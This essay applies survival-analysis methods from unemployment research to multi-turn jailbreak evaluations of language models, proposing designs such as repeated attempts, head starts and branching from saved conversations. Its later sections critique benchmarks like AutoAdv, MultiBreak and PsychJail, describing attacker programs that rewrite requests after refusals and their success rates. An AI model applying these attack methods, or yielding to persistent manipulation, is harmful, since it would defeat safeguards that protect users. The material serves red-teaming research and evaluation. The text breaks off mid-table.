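A statistical model is identified if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for each of its parts. Whether the mixed proportional hazard model is identified has been disputed almost since Lancaster introduced it in a 1979 study of unemployment. Hausman and Woutersen recount that Lancaster assumed a specific formula for every part of the model, and these formulas make it possible to tell the parts apart. With a Weibull baseline of shape a and gamma frailty, for example, the observed hazard is roughly proportional to t^(a − 1) at first and to 1/t much later, so the early data determine a and the later data can then be used to determine θ.

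Assuming the wrong frailty distribution can bias a model's estimates. Hausman and Woutersen simulated data in which every unit had some minimum hazard, which a gamma distribution does not allow. They then fitted a gamma frailty model to 10,000 observations, leaving the baseline hazard unrestricted. The true covariate coefficient was 1, but the estimates ranged from 1.11 to 1.30, depending on the size of the minimum hazard.

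Without covariates or formulas fixed in advance, the two effects cannot be told apart, as the table of θ values illustrates. Lancaster and Nickell argued in 1980 that they can never be told apart, but Elbers and Ridder replied in 1982 with a proof that one observed covariate is enough if it affects the hazard. The proof assumes that the three factors multiply, that the frailty is independent of the covariate at the start, and that the frailty has a finite mean.

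To see how a covariate helps, suppose an evaluator gives a random half of the prompts a stronger opening message, which multiplies every prompt's hazard by the same amount throughout the conversation. Both halves start with the same mix of prompts, but the half with the stronger opening loses the prompts that give way easily faster, so the average hazards of the two halves move closer together. How quickly this happens shows how much frailty varies among the prompts.

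Suppose the ordinary half follows the table and a third of the other half fails at turn 1. Cumulative success against the prompts with the stronger opening should then reach 86 percent after eight turns if θ = 0, 80 percent if θ = 1, and 77 percent if θ = 2. The two curves together can therefore separate explanations that one curve cannot, but the differences are small. Even if everything else were known exactly, telling 80 percent from 77 percent with 80 percent statistical power would take about 1,400 conversations.

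Randomisation guarantees that frailty and opening message are independent, which labour economists can seldom arrange, but it does not guarantee that the hazards are proportional. The effect of an opening message may well fade as more text follows it, and the two hazards would then converge even if all prompts had the same frailty. An analyst who assumed proportionality would wrongly infer from this convergence that the prompts differ. Van den Berg makes the general point that if the hazard need not be a product of separate factors, a model without frailty can produce every pattern that frailty produces.

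The separation fails unless the frailty distribution has a finite mean. The positive stable distributions, which all have infinite mean, turn a constant baseline into a Weibull curve with a shape parameter α below 1. The covariate still acts proportionally on this curve, so the convergence that would reveal frailty never appears. With α = 0.6, a covariate that doubles every prompt's hazard seems to raise it by only 52 percent, and a language model that never changes seems to become harder to manipulate as the conversation goes on. According to Van den Berg, Ridder proved in 1990 that every finite-mean version of the model has an infinite-mean version that fits equally well, so no data can test the finite-mean assumption.

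*The Informativeness of Estimation Moments* (Honoré, Jørgensen and de Paula, 2020) describes the same difficulty in a regression of log duration on fixed covariates. With a Weibull baseline, the regression recovers only the ratio of the coefficients β to the shape parameter, so a strong covariate with a rising hazard can give the same estimate as a weak one with a falling hazard. Some estimators avoid this problem by using the very shortest durations, before sorting has had time to act, but conversations have no durations shorter than one turn.

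With covariates that change over time, a frailty model can be identified without assuming that frailty has a finite mean. Bonev (2025) explains why in *Nonparametric Identification in Nonseparable Duration Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*. If only the current value of a covariate affects the hazard directly, then the hazards of two groups with the same value now but different past values can differ only through sorting. That assumption may be reasonable for someone looking for work. In a conversation, it comes close to assuming the answer, because earlier messages are still in the context and may be what makes the language model give way.

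### Few-point frailty and what simulations found

Heckman and Singer took a different route in 1984. They kept a formula for the baseline and let the data choose the frailty distribution, which they approximated by a small number of types. The likelihood of one unit's record is then a weighted average,

L = P1 · L1 + P2 · L2 + … + PK · LK

where Lk is the likelihood if the unit belongs to type k, and Pk is the share of that type. The analyst starts with one type, adds another wherever it raises the likelihood most, and stops when no addition helps. The burden of separating the two effects now falls on the baseline's formula. If the true baseline has some other shape, the types can absorb the difference.

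*Duration Dependence and Nonparametric Heterogeneity* (Baker and Melino, 1999) tested estimating both the baseline hazard and the frailty distribution without assuming a shape for either. It used simulated spells modelled on unemployment, with up to 40 periods and 100 samples for each set-up. Estimating just one of the two this way worked well if the other effect was absent and the analyst knew it. Estimating both this way produced a large bias towards rising hazards, because the fitted models included types that did not exist. A population with too many types should show a steeply falling hazard, so the fitted baseline had to rise to compensate.

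In one sample of 500 spells, there were two types of unit, each unit's true hazard fell over time, and the covariate's true coefficient was 1. The estimated coefficient was 0.73 with one type and 1.74 when the procedure stopped. By then the fitted baseline was rising, but the predicted share of spells still unfinished after 40 periods had barely changed. A close fit to the observed hazard is therefore no evidence that the split behind it is right. Baker and Melino suspect that this bias, rather than a better method, may explain why Heckman and Singer found rising hazards in unemployment data where earlier studies found falling ones.

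Penalizing each additional type helped a great deal. In samples of 1,000 with the same true model, the average coefficient was 1.25 without the penalty and 0.89 with it. The bias without the penalty shrank slowly as samples grew, and estimates from 100,000 spells were still noticeably imprecise.

Nicoletti and Rondinelli (2006), in *The (mis)specification of discrete time duration models with unobserved heterogeneity*, object that part of the bias in the coefficients is only a change of scale. In a model of yes-or-no outcomes, the size of every coefficient depends on how much unexplained variation the model allows for, so adding types makes all the coefficients larger. This is a fair point about the covariate, but it doesn't explain the false duration dependence, because multiplying a falling baseline by a positive constant cannot make it rise.

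Their own simulations are more encouraging. Assuming a normal distribution for frailty did little harm when the true distribution was a gamma or took only two values. Ignoring frailty, however, made hazards seem to fall even when each unit's hazard was rising. Using the wrong link function, the formula that converts the sum of effects into a probability, also distorted the time pattern. Fitting a probit model to data from a logit model changed the shape of the estimated baseline, especially at long durations.

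This seems to conflict with the errors Hausman and Woutersen found when the gamma distribution was wrongly assumed. The difference may arise because the covariates in these simulations partly varied over time, while those in the gamma example did not. *A Monte Carlo study on non-parametric estimation of duration models* (Zhang, 2003) likewise found that both effects can be estimated reliably when time-varying covariates are available. Neither result applies easily to conversations, because past messages remain in the model's input.

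### Several attempts at the same prompt

Observing the same unit more than once removes most of these requirements. According to Bonev, Honoré showed in 1993 that two spells per unit are enough to identify the model, even if frailty depends on the covariates. Bonev's own version doesn't require a finite mean or proportional covariate effects, but it does require a unit's frailty to affect both spells in the same way.

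Suppose an evaluator runs one eight-turn conversation and eight separate one-turn conversations for each prompt. If a prompt's hazard stays constant from turn to turn, the prompt is as likely to survive the long conversation as to survive all eight short ones. This holds for every prompt, so it also holds for the average across prompts, whatever the distribution of frailty. If the conversation history makes the language model easier to manipulate, a prompt is less likely to survive the long conversation than all eight short ones.

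A third of the long conversations survive under all three values of θ in the table, but the share of prompts that survive eight fresh first turns rises from 17 percent if θ = 0 to 33 percent if θ = 1 and 43 percent if θ = 2. With 400 prompts, the gap between a third and 43 percent is about 2.7 standard errors. The evaluator doesn't need a covariate, a formula for the baseline or an assumption about the tail of the frailty distribution. But the request must be comparable at every turn, which rules out attacks that become explicit only late in the conversation.

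Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer used repeated spells in this way in *Consistent Evidence on Duration Dependence of Price Changes*. Their discrete-time estimator is valid for any frailty distribution. They applied it to weekly store prices and found that differences between products and stores explain much of the fall in the observed hazard of a price change.

Labour data rarely include many repeated observations of the same person. A jobseeker may have two or three recorded spells of unemployment, years apart, and the earlier ones may have damaged later prospects. An evaluator can start hundreds of fresh conversations with the same prompt in one day, and none affects the next. The language model must stay the same throughout, because an unannounced update would make the earlier and later conversations no longer comparable. Its replies must also involve some randomness. If the model always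 gives the same reply to the same text, and the attacker's messages are fixed, every repeat will be identical.

### Choosing a model for eight turns

Many evaluations run one conversation per prompt, limit it to about eight turns, and record at most one failure in each conversation. With eight turns and no covariates, the only timing information in such data is eight hazards, one per turn. A model with a separate baseline parameter for each turn uses all eight, leaving no information to estimate frailty. Each candidate model makes a different assumption to get around this.

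**Gamma frailty.** With Λ(t) for the sum of λ(1) to λ(t), the observed hazard at turn t is

h(t) = 1 − [(1 + θΛ(t−1)) / (1 + θΛ(t))]^(1/θ)

If the baseline λ(t) is constant or follows a simple trend, two or three parameters describe the whole curve. The estimate of θ then depends on how the curve bends away from that trend, so assuming the wrong trend biases the estimate. To estimate λ(t) without assuming its shape, an analyst needs either a covariate with a proportional effect or repeated attempts.

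Frailty may also go undetected in short records. Hausman and Woutersen fitted a gamma model to the unemployment spells of 15,491 men. They found no significant differences in frailty using the first 6 weeks of data, but found significant differences using 13 or 24 weeks. A negative test for frailty after eight turns is therefore weak evidence that prompts are alike.

**Latent classes.** Here each prompt belongs to one of K classes, with share πk and hazards hk(t):

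S(t) = Σ πk · (1 − hk(1)) × (1 − hk(2)) × … × (1 − hk(t))

If each class has a constant hazard, four classes are described by seven numbers (four hazards and three class shares), so eight turns are enough in principle to estimate them. In practice, very different mixes of classes give almost the same survival curve. If the hazards may also change over time, one conversation per prompt is not enough to distinguish differences between classes from changes within them, and an unpenalised search for more classes is likely to repeat the error that Baker and Melino found. Repeated attempts at each prompt reveal the classes as groups of prompts with similar success rates.

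**A share that never fails.** Medical statisticians call this a cure model, after patients who will never relapse, and labour researchers speak of movers and stayers. A share c of prompts has a hazard of zero, and the others have survival curve S1(t):

S(t) = c + (1 − c) · S1(t)

A cure model suits a benchmark where the language model seems never to give way on some prompts. To estimate c, the evaluator must continue the conversations until almost none of the remaining prompts fail, and eight turns are usually too few. For the observed hazards in the table, a cure model in which 25 percent of prompts never fail and the others fail with a constant probability of 24 percent per turn stays within about two percentage points of the observed cumulative success at every turn. That gap is smaller than the standard error of each cumulative figure, which is four to five points with 100 conversations.

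The two curves diverge only later. The cure model can never exceed 75 percent, while a gamma model with θ = 1 and a constant baseline reaches 83 percent by turn 20 and 93 percent by turn 50. Baker and Melino had the same problem with their sample of 500 spells. Their fitted model with one type implied that some spells would never end, and the model with the final set of types implied that all of them would, but the two agreed closely over the 40 periods observed.

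Repeated attempts on a single prompt give a more precise estimate of how often it gives way, but they can't prove that it never will. If 300 fresh attempts all fail to break a prompt, the chance that any one attempt succeeds is probably below 1 percent.

**Random effects in a turn-by-turn logit.** In data with one row per conversation and turn, the log-odds of failure at turn t are

log[h / (1 − h)] = a(t) + x(t)′β + u

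Here a(t) is the effect of the turn, x(t) describes the current message, and u is a prompt's own susceptibility, drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ². This model is the most convenient of the four because standard software can fit it. The results of Nicoletti and Rondinelli suggest that assuming a normal distribution is not a serious problem, at least with 40 periods and informative covariates.

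σ is hard to estimate reliably with only one conversation per prompt. Each record is then a series of failed attempts, ending in at most one success. It doesn't show directly whether the prompt was hard or the attacker unlucky, so the estimate of σ depends on the assumed normal distribution, the link function and any limits the analyst places on a(t). The software will often report a value anyway, sometimes with a small standard error. If several conversations share a prompt, they have the same u, so σ can be estimated from how closely their outcomes agree, without restricting a(t).

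The term u corrects only for sorting between prompts. An attack program that writes new messages each time will be more persuasive in some conversations than in others, and the conversations with weaker messages tend to survive. This lowers the later values of a(t) even when a single prompt is repeated a thousand times. The evaluator can prevent this by using the same messages in every repeat, or by recording the messages and including their differences in x(t).

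## Designs from unemployment research and their equivalents for conversations

Labour economists have tried to separate sorting from duration dependence by following the same people through two spells of unemployment, by comparing people who had more or less warning of a layoff, and by assigning lengths of unemployment to fictitious jobseekers. Their estimates of the share of the decline in job-finding rates due to sorting range from a quarter to nearly all. All three designs can be used for conversations, where an evaluator controls much more than an economist does.

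### The same worker twice

*Decomposing Duration Dependence in a Stopping Time Model* (Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer, 2023) used Austrian social security records from 1986 to 2007. For 783,810 workers, the records contain two jobless spells that each ended within 104 weeks. On average, the spells lasted 19 weeks and the work between them lasted 71 weeks.

In the Austrian records, the correlation between the lengths of a person's first and second unemployment spells is 0.24. It would be zero if all workers had the same prospects, and one if each worker took exactly as long to find a job the second time as the first.

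To get from this correlation to hazards, Alvarez and colleagues assume that a worker's net benefit from having a job drifts randomly, and that the worker takes a job once it reaches a threshold. Two numbers then determine each worker's hazard curve, whose shape may differ between workers. The observed hazard peaks at 4.5 to 5.0 percent per week after nine and a half weeks and falls to about 0.9 percent after a year. With sorting removed, the hazard rises until week 19, peaks at 7.0 to 7.7 percent, and is still around 4 percent after a year. Sorting alone lowers the observed hazard by about 65 percent in the first half year and by over 90 percent in two years. Most of this reduction comes from differences between workers that the records don't contain. Individual prospects still worsen eventually, since the hazard without sorting is less than a quarter of its peak after two years.

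The Austrian data are also evidence against the mixed proportional hazard model, in which every worker's hazard has the same shape. Under that model, people with a shorter first spell should have a higher hazard at every point of the second. But between weeks 10 and 25 of the second spell, workers whose first spell had lasted 10 to 14 weeks found jobs faster than those whose first had lasted 0 to 4 weeks. An evaluator can run the same check with two conversations per prompt. A benchmark would fail this check if the language model gave way on some prompts either immediately or hardly ever, and on others only after about six turns.

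The equivalent of a second unemployment spell is a second fresh attempt at the same prompt. Two one-turn attempts per prompt are enough to estimate how much sorting to expect. In the earlier example with two kinds of prompt, 21 percent of single attempts succeed, and both attempts succeed on about 8 percent of prompts. If p is the chance that an attempt on a given prompt succeeds, the 8 percent estimates the average of p², so the variance of p is 0.080 − 0.21² = 0.036. As before, sorting should then lower the hazard by 0.046 between turns 1 and 2 of a conversation. If the hazard falls by less than that when the attacker repeats the request, the conversation has made the surviving prompts easier to break.

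### A head start

Bhagia used a US survey of people who had lost their jobs, covering 1996 to 2020. In the sample, 2,216 people had received more than two months' notice of the layoff and 1,959 had received one to two months'. Longer notice gives people more time to look for work before they become unemployed. Bhagia weighted the groups to match on age, tenure, industry and other characteristics. Within 12 weeks, 56.6 percent of the long-notice group and 48.7 percent of the short-notice group had left unemployment, counting those who went straight into a new job. After that, the long-notice group left unemployment more slowly than the short-notice group, and by week 48 the shares still out of work were almost equal.

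Bhagia's explanation is that the head start removed more of the employable people from the long-notice group, so those who remained had worse prospects on average. The size of the reversal then indicates how much workers differ. This inference assumes that the length of notice was unrelated to unrecorded differences between workers once the groups had been matched, and that it had no direct effect on anyone's chances after the first 12 weeks. Bhagia also fitted a looser model that allowed both assumptions to fail. It fitted best when both held, although Bhagia could not show that the data identify all of its parameters.

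The observed exit rate fell by 43.6 percent from the first 12 weeks to the next 12, while an individual's chance of leaving fell by 33.6 percent. Bhagia attributes the difference, about a quarter of the decline, to sorting. For a worker of average prospects, the chance of leaving unemployment in each successive 12-week period was 0.53, 0.35, 0.61 and 0.61. Because this chance was no lower in the last period than in the first, sorting can account for the whole net decline in the observed exit rate over 48 weeks. The last two estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.09.

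An evaluator can give prompts a head start too. The evaluator first makes one attempt on each of a random half of the prompts, in a fresh conversation, and sets aside those on which it succeeds. The evaluator then starts the multi-turn conversations with all the remaining prompts. Bhagia had to assume that notice had no later effect, but here the extra attempt leaves nothing in the model's context.

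In the two-type example, the half with the head start has a hazard of 0.164 at turn 1, while the ordinary half starts at 0.210. If all prompts were alike, both would start at 0.210. By turn 2, the ordinary half has also been through one attempt, but that attempt is still in context. If the attacker repeats the same request and the history has no effect, the ordinary half's hazard at turn 2 will also be 0.164. If each prompt's chance of giving way grows by 10 percent per turn, that hazard will be 0.181. The gap of 1.6 percentage points is the effect of the history alone. To detect it with 80 percent power, the evaluator would need about 8,300 surviving conversations in each half.

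### Invented jobseekers

Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, sent 12,054 fictitious résumés to 3,040 job openings in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They randomly gave each applicant either a current job or a gap of 1 to 36 months since the last one. About 7 percent of the résumés with a one-month gap led to an invitation to interview, known as a callback. At eight months the rate was about 4 percent, and longer gaps made little difference.

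Sorting among the applicants can't explain this decline, because résumés with long gaps were otherwise like the rest. Sorting among real jobseekers may still be the underlying cause. If less productive people stay unemployed longer, an employer can reasonably treat a long gap as a bad sign, which lowers the chances of everyone who has one. Kroft and colleagues found that gaps hurt applicants more in cities with low unemployment, where a long search reveals more about the applicant. They doubt that separating sorting from true duration dependence makes sense when one can cause the other. Similarly, a language model that has refused eight requests might treat the user as hostile and become harder to manipulate.

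Other researchers have not reliably reproduced the result. *Determinants of Callbacks to Job Applications* (Farber, Silverman and von Wachter, 2016) used résumés of experienced, college-educated women and found no relationship between callbacks and the length of unemployment. These applicants were older than those in the 2013 experiment, so *Whom Do Employers Want?* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2018) tested whether age explained the disagreement. The researchers sent 8,488 résumés for applicants aged 22 to 61 to 2,122 job postings. The callback rate was 11.0 percent for applicants who had just lost their jobs, and 11.8, 12.3 and 11.9 percent after 4, 12 and 24 weeks of unemployment. It was clearly lower only at 52 weeks, when it was 9.1 percent. This pattern did not depend on age.

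Each employer received four résumés, so Farber and colleagues could also compare applicants for the same job. Most postings were uninformative, because 1,601 employers called nobody back and 37 called everybody. Among the other 484, between 42 and 45 percent of the résumés with gaps of up to 24 weeks got a callback, compared with 33 percent of those with a 52-week gap.

The state of the labour market doesn't explain the discrepancy either. Unemployment in the eight cities of the 2018 experiment averaged about 4 percent, less than half the level during the 2013 experiment. If gaps hurt more when jobs are plentiful, the later experiment should have found a larger effect. Two careful randomised experiments can find different effects of the same gap for reasons nobody has identified, so it makes sense to test an assigned conversation history on several models and sets of prompts.

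### Why the estimates disagree

A drop in callbacks can be much larger than the resulting drop in hiring. In *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in the Job Finding Rate*, Jarosch and Pilossoph (2018) built a model of hiring that reproduces the callback results of Kroft and colleagues. Employers in the model skip an interview only when they are fairly sure it would not lead to a hire, so few of the lost interviews would have led to jobs. If employers ignored how long applicants had been out of work, the long-term unemployed would get almost twice as many interviews, but their job-finding rate would rise by only 3 percent. In the model, sorting accounts for more than 90 percent of the decline in job finding at every duration.

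That figure depends on what the model leaves out. In its basic version, unemployment can harm someone's chances only through discrimination by employers, so any decline that discrimination can't explain counts as sorting. In an extended version, where skills fade and applicants compete for the same job, ending discrimination raises the job-finding rate by up to 8 percent. Neither version allows for people searching less over time.

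*Duration Dependence in Finding a Job* (Lalive, Osikominu and colleagues, 2026) measures search effort using the monthly diaries in which Swiss jobseekers on unemployment benefits must list their applications. The researchers digitised the diaries of about 15,000 people, covering more than 600,000 applications and their outcomes. The average number of applications fell from 11 in the first month to slightly under 10 after a year, but for any given person it fell from 11 to 8. People who stay unemployed longer send more applications from the beginning, so here sorting hides most of the individual decline.

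Lalive and colleagues could make this comparison within individuals because people send applications every month. The same comparison is biased for interviews and job offers, which are rare and tend to come at the end of a spell. This problem is extreme in conversations if the evaluation stops at the first failure, because the failure is then always at the last turn. Comparing late turns with early ones in the same conversation would therefore make the hazard seem to rise even if it were constant.

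The Swiss researchers instead estimated a model of both sides of the labor market. The rate of finding a job fell from 7 percent in the first month to 4.5 percent after a year. They attribute 35 percent of this decline to reduced search, 26 percent to fewer offers from employers and 39 percent to sorting.

| Study | Source of evidence | Outcome | Estimated role of sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and colleagues | Two jobless spells per worker | Return to work | Lowers the hazard by 65% in half a year and over 90% in two years |
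| Bhagia | Length of layoff notice | Leaving unemployment | About a quarter of the decline over 24 weeks, most or all over 48 |
| Kroft and colleagues | Randomly assigned gaps | Callback | None, by design |
| Jarosch and Pilossoph | Hiring model fitted to callbacks and job finding | Finding a job | Over 90% of the decline |
| Lalive and colleagues | Search diaries and a model | Finding a job | 39% of the decline over about a year |

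The samples also differ. Many Austrian workers return to the same employer after a seasonal layoff, and Alvarez and colleagues found that sorting in the first 25 weeks was strongest among those likely to do so. Bhagia excluded people who expected their old employer to take them back. This may partly explain why sorting matters so much more in the first half year in the Austrian estimates than in the American ones.

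Evaluations of language models can disagree for the same reasons. A judge that counts any partial answer as a failure measures something closer to a callback than to a job. Also, a result for turns 1 to 4 may not hold for turns 5 to 20.

### A crossed experiment

A fictitious résumé can show an employer a gap in employment, but it cannot reproduce the loss of skills that may occur during one. An assigned conversation history comes much closer to reproducing the effects of a real conversation, because a language model carries only the text from one turn to the next, unless the service stores memories or hidden reasoning between turns. If an evaluator inserts eight earlier turns, the model's next reply depends on them just as it would if the exchange had taken place.

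The full experiment tests every prompt at every history length. For each prompt, the evaluator writes one final request and places it, with the same wording, after histories of, say, zero, two, four and eight turns. Histories of small talk test the effect of the number of turns alone, while histories in which the user argues for the request also test the effect of the arguments. The evaluator generates many replies for each combination of prompt and length, at the model's normal level of randomness. A judge sees only the request and the final reply, so that a long transcript cannot affect the verdict. The evaluator also runs the combinations in random order, in case the developer updates the model partway through.

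This design tests every prompt at both zero and eight turns, so the mix of hard and easy prompts is the same at both lengths and sorting between prompts cannot affect the comparison. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts the attack's success rate without a history from its success rate with one, then averages the differences across prompts. Prompts on which the attack never succeeds at any length belong in this average, with a difference of zero. If half the prompts are like that, leaving them out would double the estimated effect.

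The precision of the average depends on two things. Let n be the number of prompts, m the number of draws per cell, p the typical success rate and σ the standard deviation of the true effect across prompts. With two history lengths, the standard error of the average effect is

SE = √[(σ² + 2p(1 − p)/m) / n]

The term 2p(1 − p)/m is the sampling variance of one prompt's difference. Suppose there are 200 prompts and 50 draws per cell, the success rate is near 0.2, and the effects vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sampling variance is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.8/50 = 0.0064, and the variance of the true effects is 0.01. Adding them gives 0.0164, and dividing by 200 gives 0.000082. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.0091, or about 0.9 percentage points. The experiment would therefore have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 2.5 percentage points.

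| Prompts | Draws per cell | Total draws | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 20,000 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 100 | 40,000 | 0.81 |
| 400 | 25 | 20,000 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 0.65 |

Doubling the draws helps less than spreading the original 20,000 over twice as many prompts. With 200 prompts, no number of draws can bring the standard error below 0.71 points, because the effect differs from prompt to prompt. An analyst who treated all 20,000 draws as independent would report a standard error of 0.57 points. That is right for the average effect on these 200 prompts, but too small for a claim about prompts in general.

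Repeated draws still help show how much the effects vary between prompts. The difference for a single prompt has a standard error of 8 points, too large for the evaluator to conclude much about that prompt. But across all the prompts, the evaluator can estimate the variance of the true effects by subtracting the sampling variance of 0.0064 from the observed variance of the differences. This variation matters because an average effect of 3 points could mean that every prompt becomes slightly easier or that a few become much easier, and these call for different repairs.

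Comparing within prompts makes the estimate much more precise. Suppose instead that the evaluator gives 100 prompts no history and another 100 a long one, with 100 draws for each prompt, or 20,000 in total as before. If the prompts' success rates have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, four times as large as in the within-prompt comparison, because one group may contain easier prompts.

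The histories are a sample too. If one text about the weather serves as the long history for all 200 prompts, the result may reflect something peculiar to that text. If the effects of different texts vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, using a single text raises the standard error of the estimated effect of long histories in general from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Using 20 texts, each for ten prompts, raises it only to 1.1 points.

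### Who writes the history

The most realistic histories come from letting the model hold the conversations itself. But if conversations stop at the first failure, only those without a failure grow long. In the two-type example, easy prompts make up half of the benchmark but only 12 percent of the conversations that reach turn 5. Comparing within prompts corrects this imbalance only if every prompt has some long histories. With an easy prompt, the model gets through eight turns without failing in fewer than 2 percent of conversations, so 50 attempts would typically produce one such history or none. These histories might also be unusual, because the model may have started with a particularly firm refusal.

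Scripted histories avoid this selection. The evaluator writes both sides of the conversation, or has another model write them, and gives every prompt a history of every length. However, the scripts attribute replies to the model that it might never have given. *TurnWise* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' single-turn and multi-turn performance, reports that scores changed when a weaker model wrote the earlier replies, although the ranking of the models usually did not.

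Stable rankings are reassuring for comparing models, but less so for testing whether longer conversations make a given model easier to manipulate. An eight-turn script contains four times as many replies that the model didn't write as a two-turn script. If those replies make the model easier to manipulate because they are out of character, the effect will grow with the length of the history and look like duration dependence.

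A compromise is to start from existing conversations and change only part of them. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes experiments on tasks that a simulated user reveals piece by piece. The researchers replay each finished conversation with the same user messages but alter the model's earlier replies, either throughout or one turn at a time, and include a control matched for length. This isolates the effect of the model's own words, but it leaves out any effect the altered replies would have had on the user's next message. That omission matters for attacks because a real attacker adapts to each refusal.

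For some attacks, the evaluator can let the model write its own replies without introducing selection. If the early messages contain nothing the model could fail on, every conversation reaches the final request. This works for neutral small talk and for attacks that make the harmful request only at the end. It doesn't work when the user argues from the start, as in the conversations about stereotypes, because the model can then give way at any turn.

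### Branching from a saved conversation

Bhagia points out that repeated spells capture only differences that stay the same from one spell to the next. A worker's savings or entitlement to benefits may have changed by the second spell. Fresh attempts at a prompt have a similar limitation. They show how prompts differ, but chance events early in a conversation can also make one attempt at a prompt easier than another.

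Suppose an evaluator runs the same prompt many times. In half of the conversations, the model's first reply happens to be a firm refusal, and the attacker then has a 10 percent chance of success at every later turn. In the other half, the first reply is hesitant and the chance is 30 percent. Nothing after the first reply changes these chances. Over the next five turns, the hazard across all these conversations is 0.200, 0.188, 0.175, 0.164 and 0.154. It falls because the attacker succeeds sooner in the conversations with a hesitant start, which then drop out. Since the prompt is always the same, an analyst might wrongly conclude that each further turn makes the model firmer.

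To settle the matter, the evaluator has to save conversations partway through and continue each of them many times. Rerunning the prompt from the beginning is not enough, because each new conversation gets its own first reply and shows only one continuation of it. For example, the evaluator might save 40 conversations after the first reply and generate 50 continuations from each. If the saved conversations were all equally easy to break, their success rates at the next turn would differ only by sampling noise, with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. In this example, the rates would instead cluster around 10 and 30 percent, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. Among the continuations of any one saved conversation, the hazard would stay level from turn to turn, which correctly describes the later turns.

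Saved conversations also reduce the problem with natural histories. The evaluator can take a conversation that has survived four turns and put the final request to the model twice, once after the full history and once with turns 2 to 4 removed. Both versions have the same prompt and first reply, so survival cannot make one group easier than the other. The result applies only to conversations that survive that long, and the shortened version must still make sense.

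Continuations from turn 1 reveal differences that the first reply created, but a chance concession at turn 3 will again divide the continuations into those where the model is easier to manipulate and those where it is harder. To detect that, the evaluator has to save conversations again after turn 3. With 40 saved conversations and 50 continuations of each, every additional save point requires 2,000 more continuations per prompt, so evaluators would probably do this for a few dozen prompts rather than a whole benchmark.

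## What attack success by turn shows in benchmarks

Most published benchmarks count how many attacks have succeeded by each turn, and few save conversations and branch from them. Some papers treat the rising count of successes as evidence that the model's defences weaken.

### Five turns against five tries

The July 2025 version of *AutoAdv* reports success rates of 35 percent in one turn and 86 percent in five. Both appear to be for the same target, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. The paper plots success against the turn limit only for that model, and the largest gain it reports from extra turns is 51 points, the difference between the two rates. The attacker was also the same, a program in which a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal and stops once it succeeds.

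If the five turns were independent tries, each with a 35 percent chance, total success would be

1 − 0.65^5 = 0.88

That is two points more than AutoAdv achieved, so the rise from 35 to 86 percent does not require a weakening model. But the calculation assumes that all prompts are equally hard. If each try had a 60 percent chance on half the prompts and a 10 percent chance on the rest, the first try would still succeed 35 percent of the time, but five tries would succeed on only 70 percent of the prompts. The other 16 points would then need another cause, such as a weakening model or an attacker that improves. If the chances varied less, following a beta distribution with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.09, five tries would reach 86 percent without another cause.

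Real attacks seem to vary by more than that. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several collections of scripted attacks repeatedly, each time in a fresh conversation. One older collection, CoSafe, succeeded against the model Qwen3-8B 34 percent of the time on the first try, close to AutoAdv's 35 percent. 56 percent of its scripts succeeded within five tries, and 63 percent within ten. If all the scripts had been equally effective, 87 percent would have succeeded within five.

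If AutoAdv's prompts varied as much as that, its later turns succeeded far more often than fresh repeats of its first turn would have. But Song and colleagues sent the same messages every time, so a badly worded script stayed badly worded, whereas AutoAdv uses each refusal to try something else. The two percentages therefore don't show whether the model weakened as the conversation went on.

The November 2025 version of *AutoAdv* reports a 95 percent success rate against the same model within six turns, which it describes as a 24 percent improvement over one turn. If that means percentage points, the hazard (the success rate among prompts that had not yet given way) was about 71 percent on the first turn and averaged 30 percent over the next five. In the July version, it was 35 percent on the first turn and averaged 32 percent afterwards. The hazard thus fell much more steeply with the better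 opening message, as one would expect if that message broke most of the easy prompts immediately.

### Grouping prompts by the length that worked

*MultiBreak* is a collection of 10,389 scripted attacks, each two to six messages long, on 2,665 prompts. Song and colleagues grouped the scripts by length and compared each group with single-message attacks that another program wrote for the same prompts. The scripts' advantage grew with length, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that more turns expose more weaknesses. They describe the groups as prompts sorted by how many turns a successful jailbreak required.

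Sorting prompts by the turn at which they first give way can produce this pattern even when conversation length has no effect. In the earlier example, each turn has a 40 percent chance of succeeding on an easy prompt and a 2 percent chance on a hard one. Among prompts that first give way at turn 2, a single message in a fresh conversation would succeed 37 percent of the time. Among those that first give way at turn 6, it would succeed 26 percent of the time, because more of them are hard. The multi-turn attack succeeded on every prompt in both groups, because the groups include only prompts that gave way. Its advantage over a single message therefore grows from 63 to 74 percentage points.

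MultiBreak formed its groups somewhat differently. For each prompt, the program drew three lengths at random and wrote a script of each length. It kept a new script only if the script succeeded in at least 75 percent of the pairings of target models and judges. A shorter script might also have worked, so the length of a kept script doesn't show how many turns the prompt needed. The random draw would have allowed a fair comparison of success rates between all six-message scripts and all two-message scripts, but the filter left only successful scripts in each group. The single-message attacks used for comparison did not have to pass the same filter.

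Song and colleagues avoid this problem in a smaller experiment in the same paper, where they attacked three models with each of 50 new prompts at three lengths. Averaged over the models, success was 10 percent with the original one-message request, 17 percent with scripts of two to six turns, and 16 percent with scripts of seven to ten. The rise from 10 to 17 percent could reflect wording as well as length, because a trained attacker wrote the scripts but not the original requests. Comparing the shorter scripts with the longer ones is a better test of length. Between those two, success fell by six points on Llama-3.1-8B and rose by one or two on the other models. With 50 prompts, each rate has a standard error of up to about five points. The attacker had also trained mainly on two to six turns, and its longer scripts strayed further from the original request, so the experiment could have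 missed a modest effect of length.

### An attacker rewarded for speed

In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate attacker, itself a language model, to persuade each of four small open models. They tested each attacker on 543 prompts, with five turns per conversation. Successful attacks took 1.20 to 1.37 turns on average, depending on the target, and the median was 1 for all four.

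These averages leave out the prompts that never gave way, nearly a fifth of the total for two of the models. The cumulative success rates are more informative, since they can be converted into hazards:

| Target model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turns 4 and 5 together |
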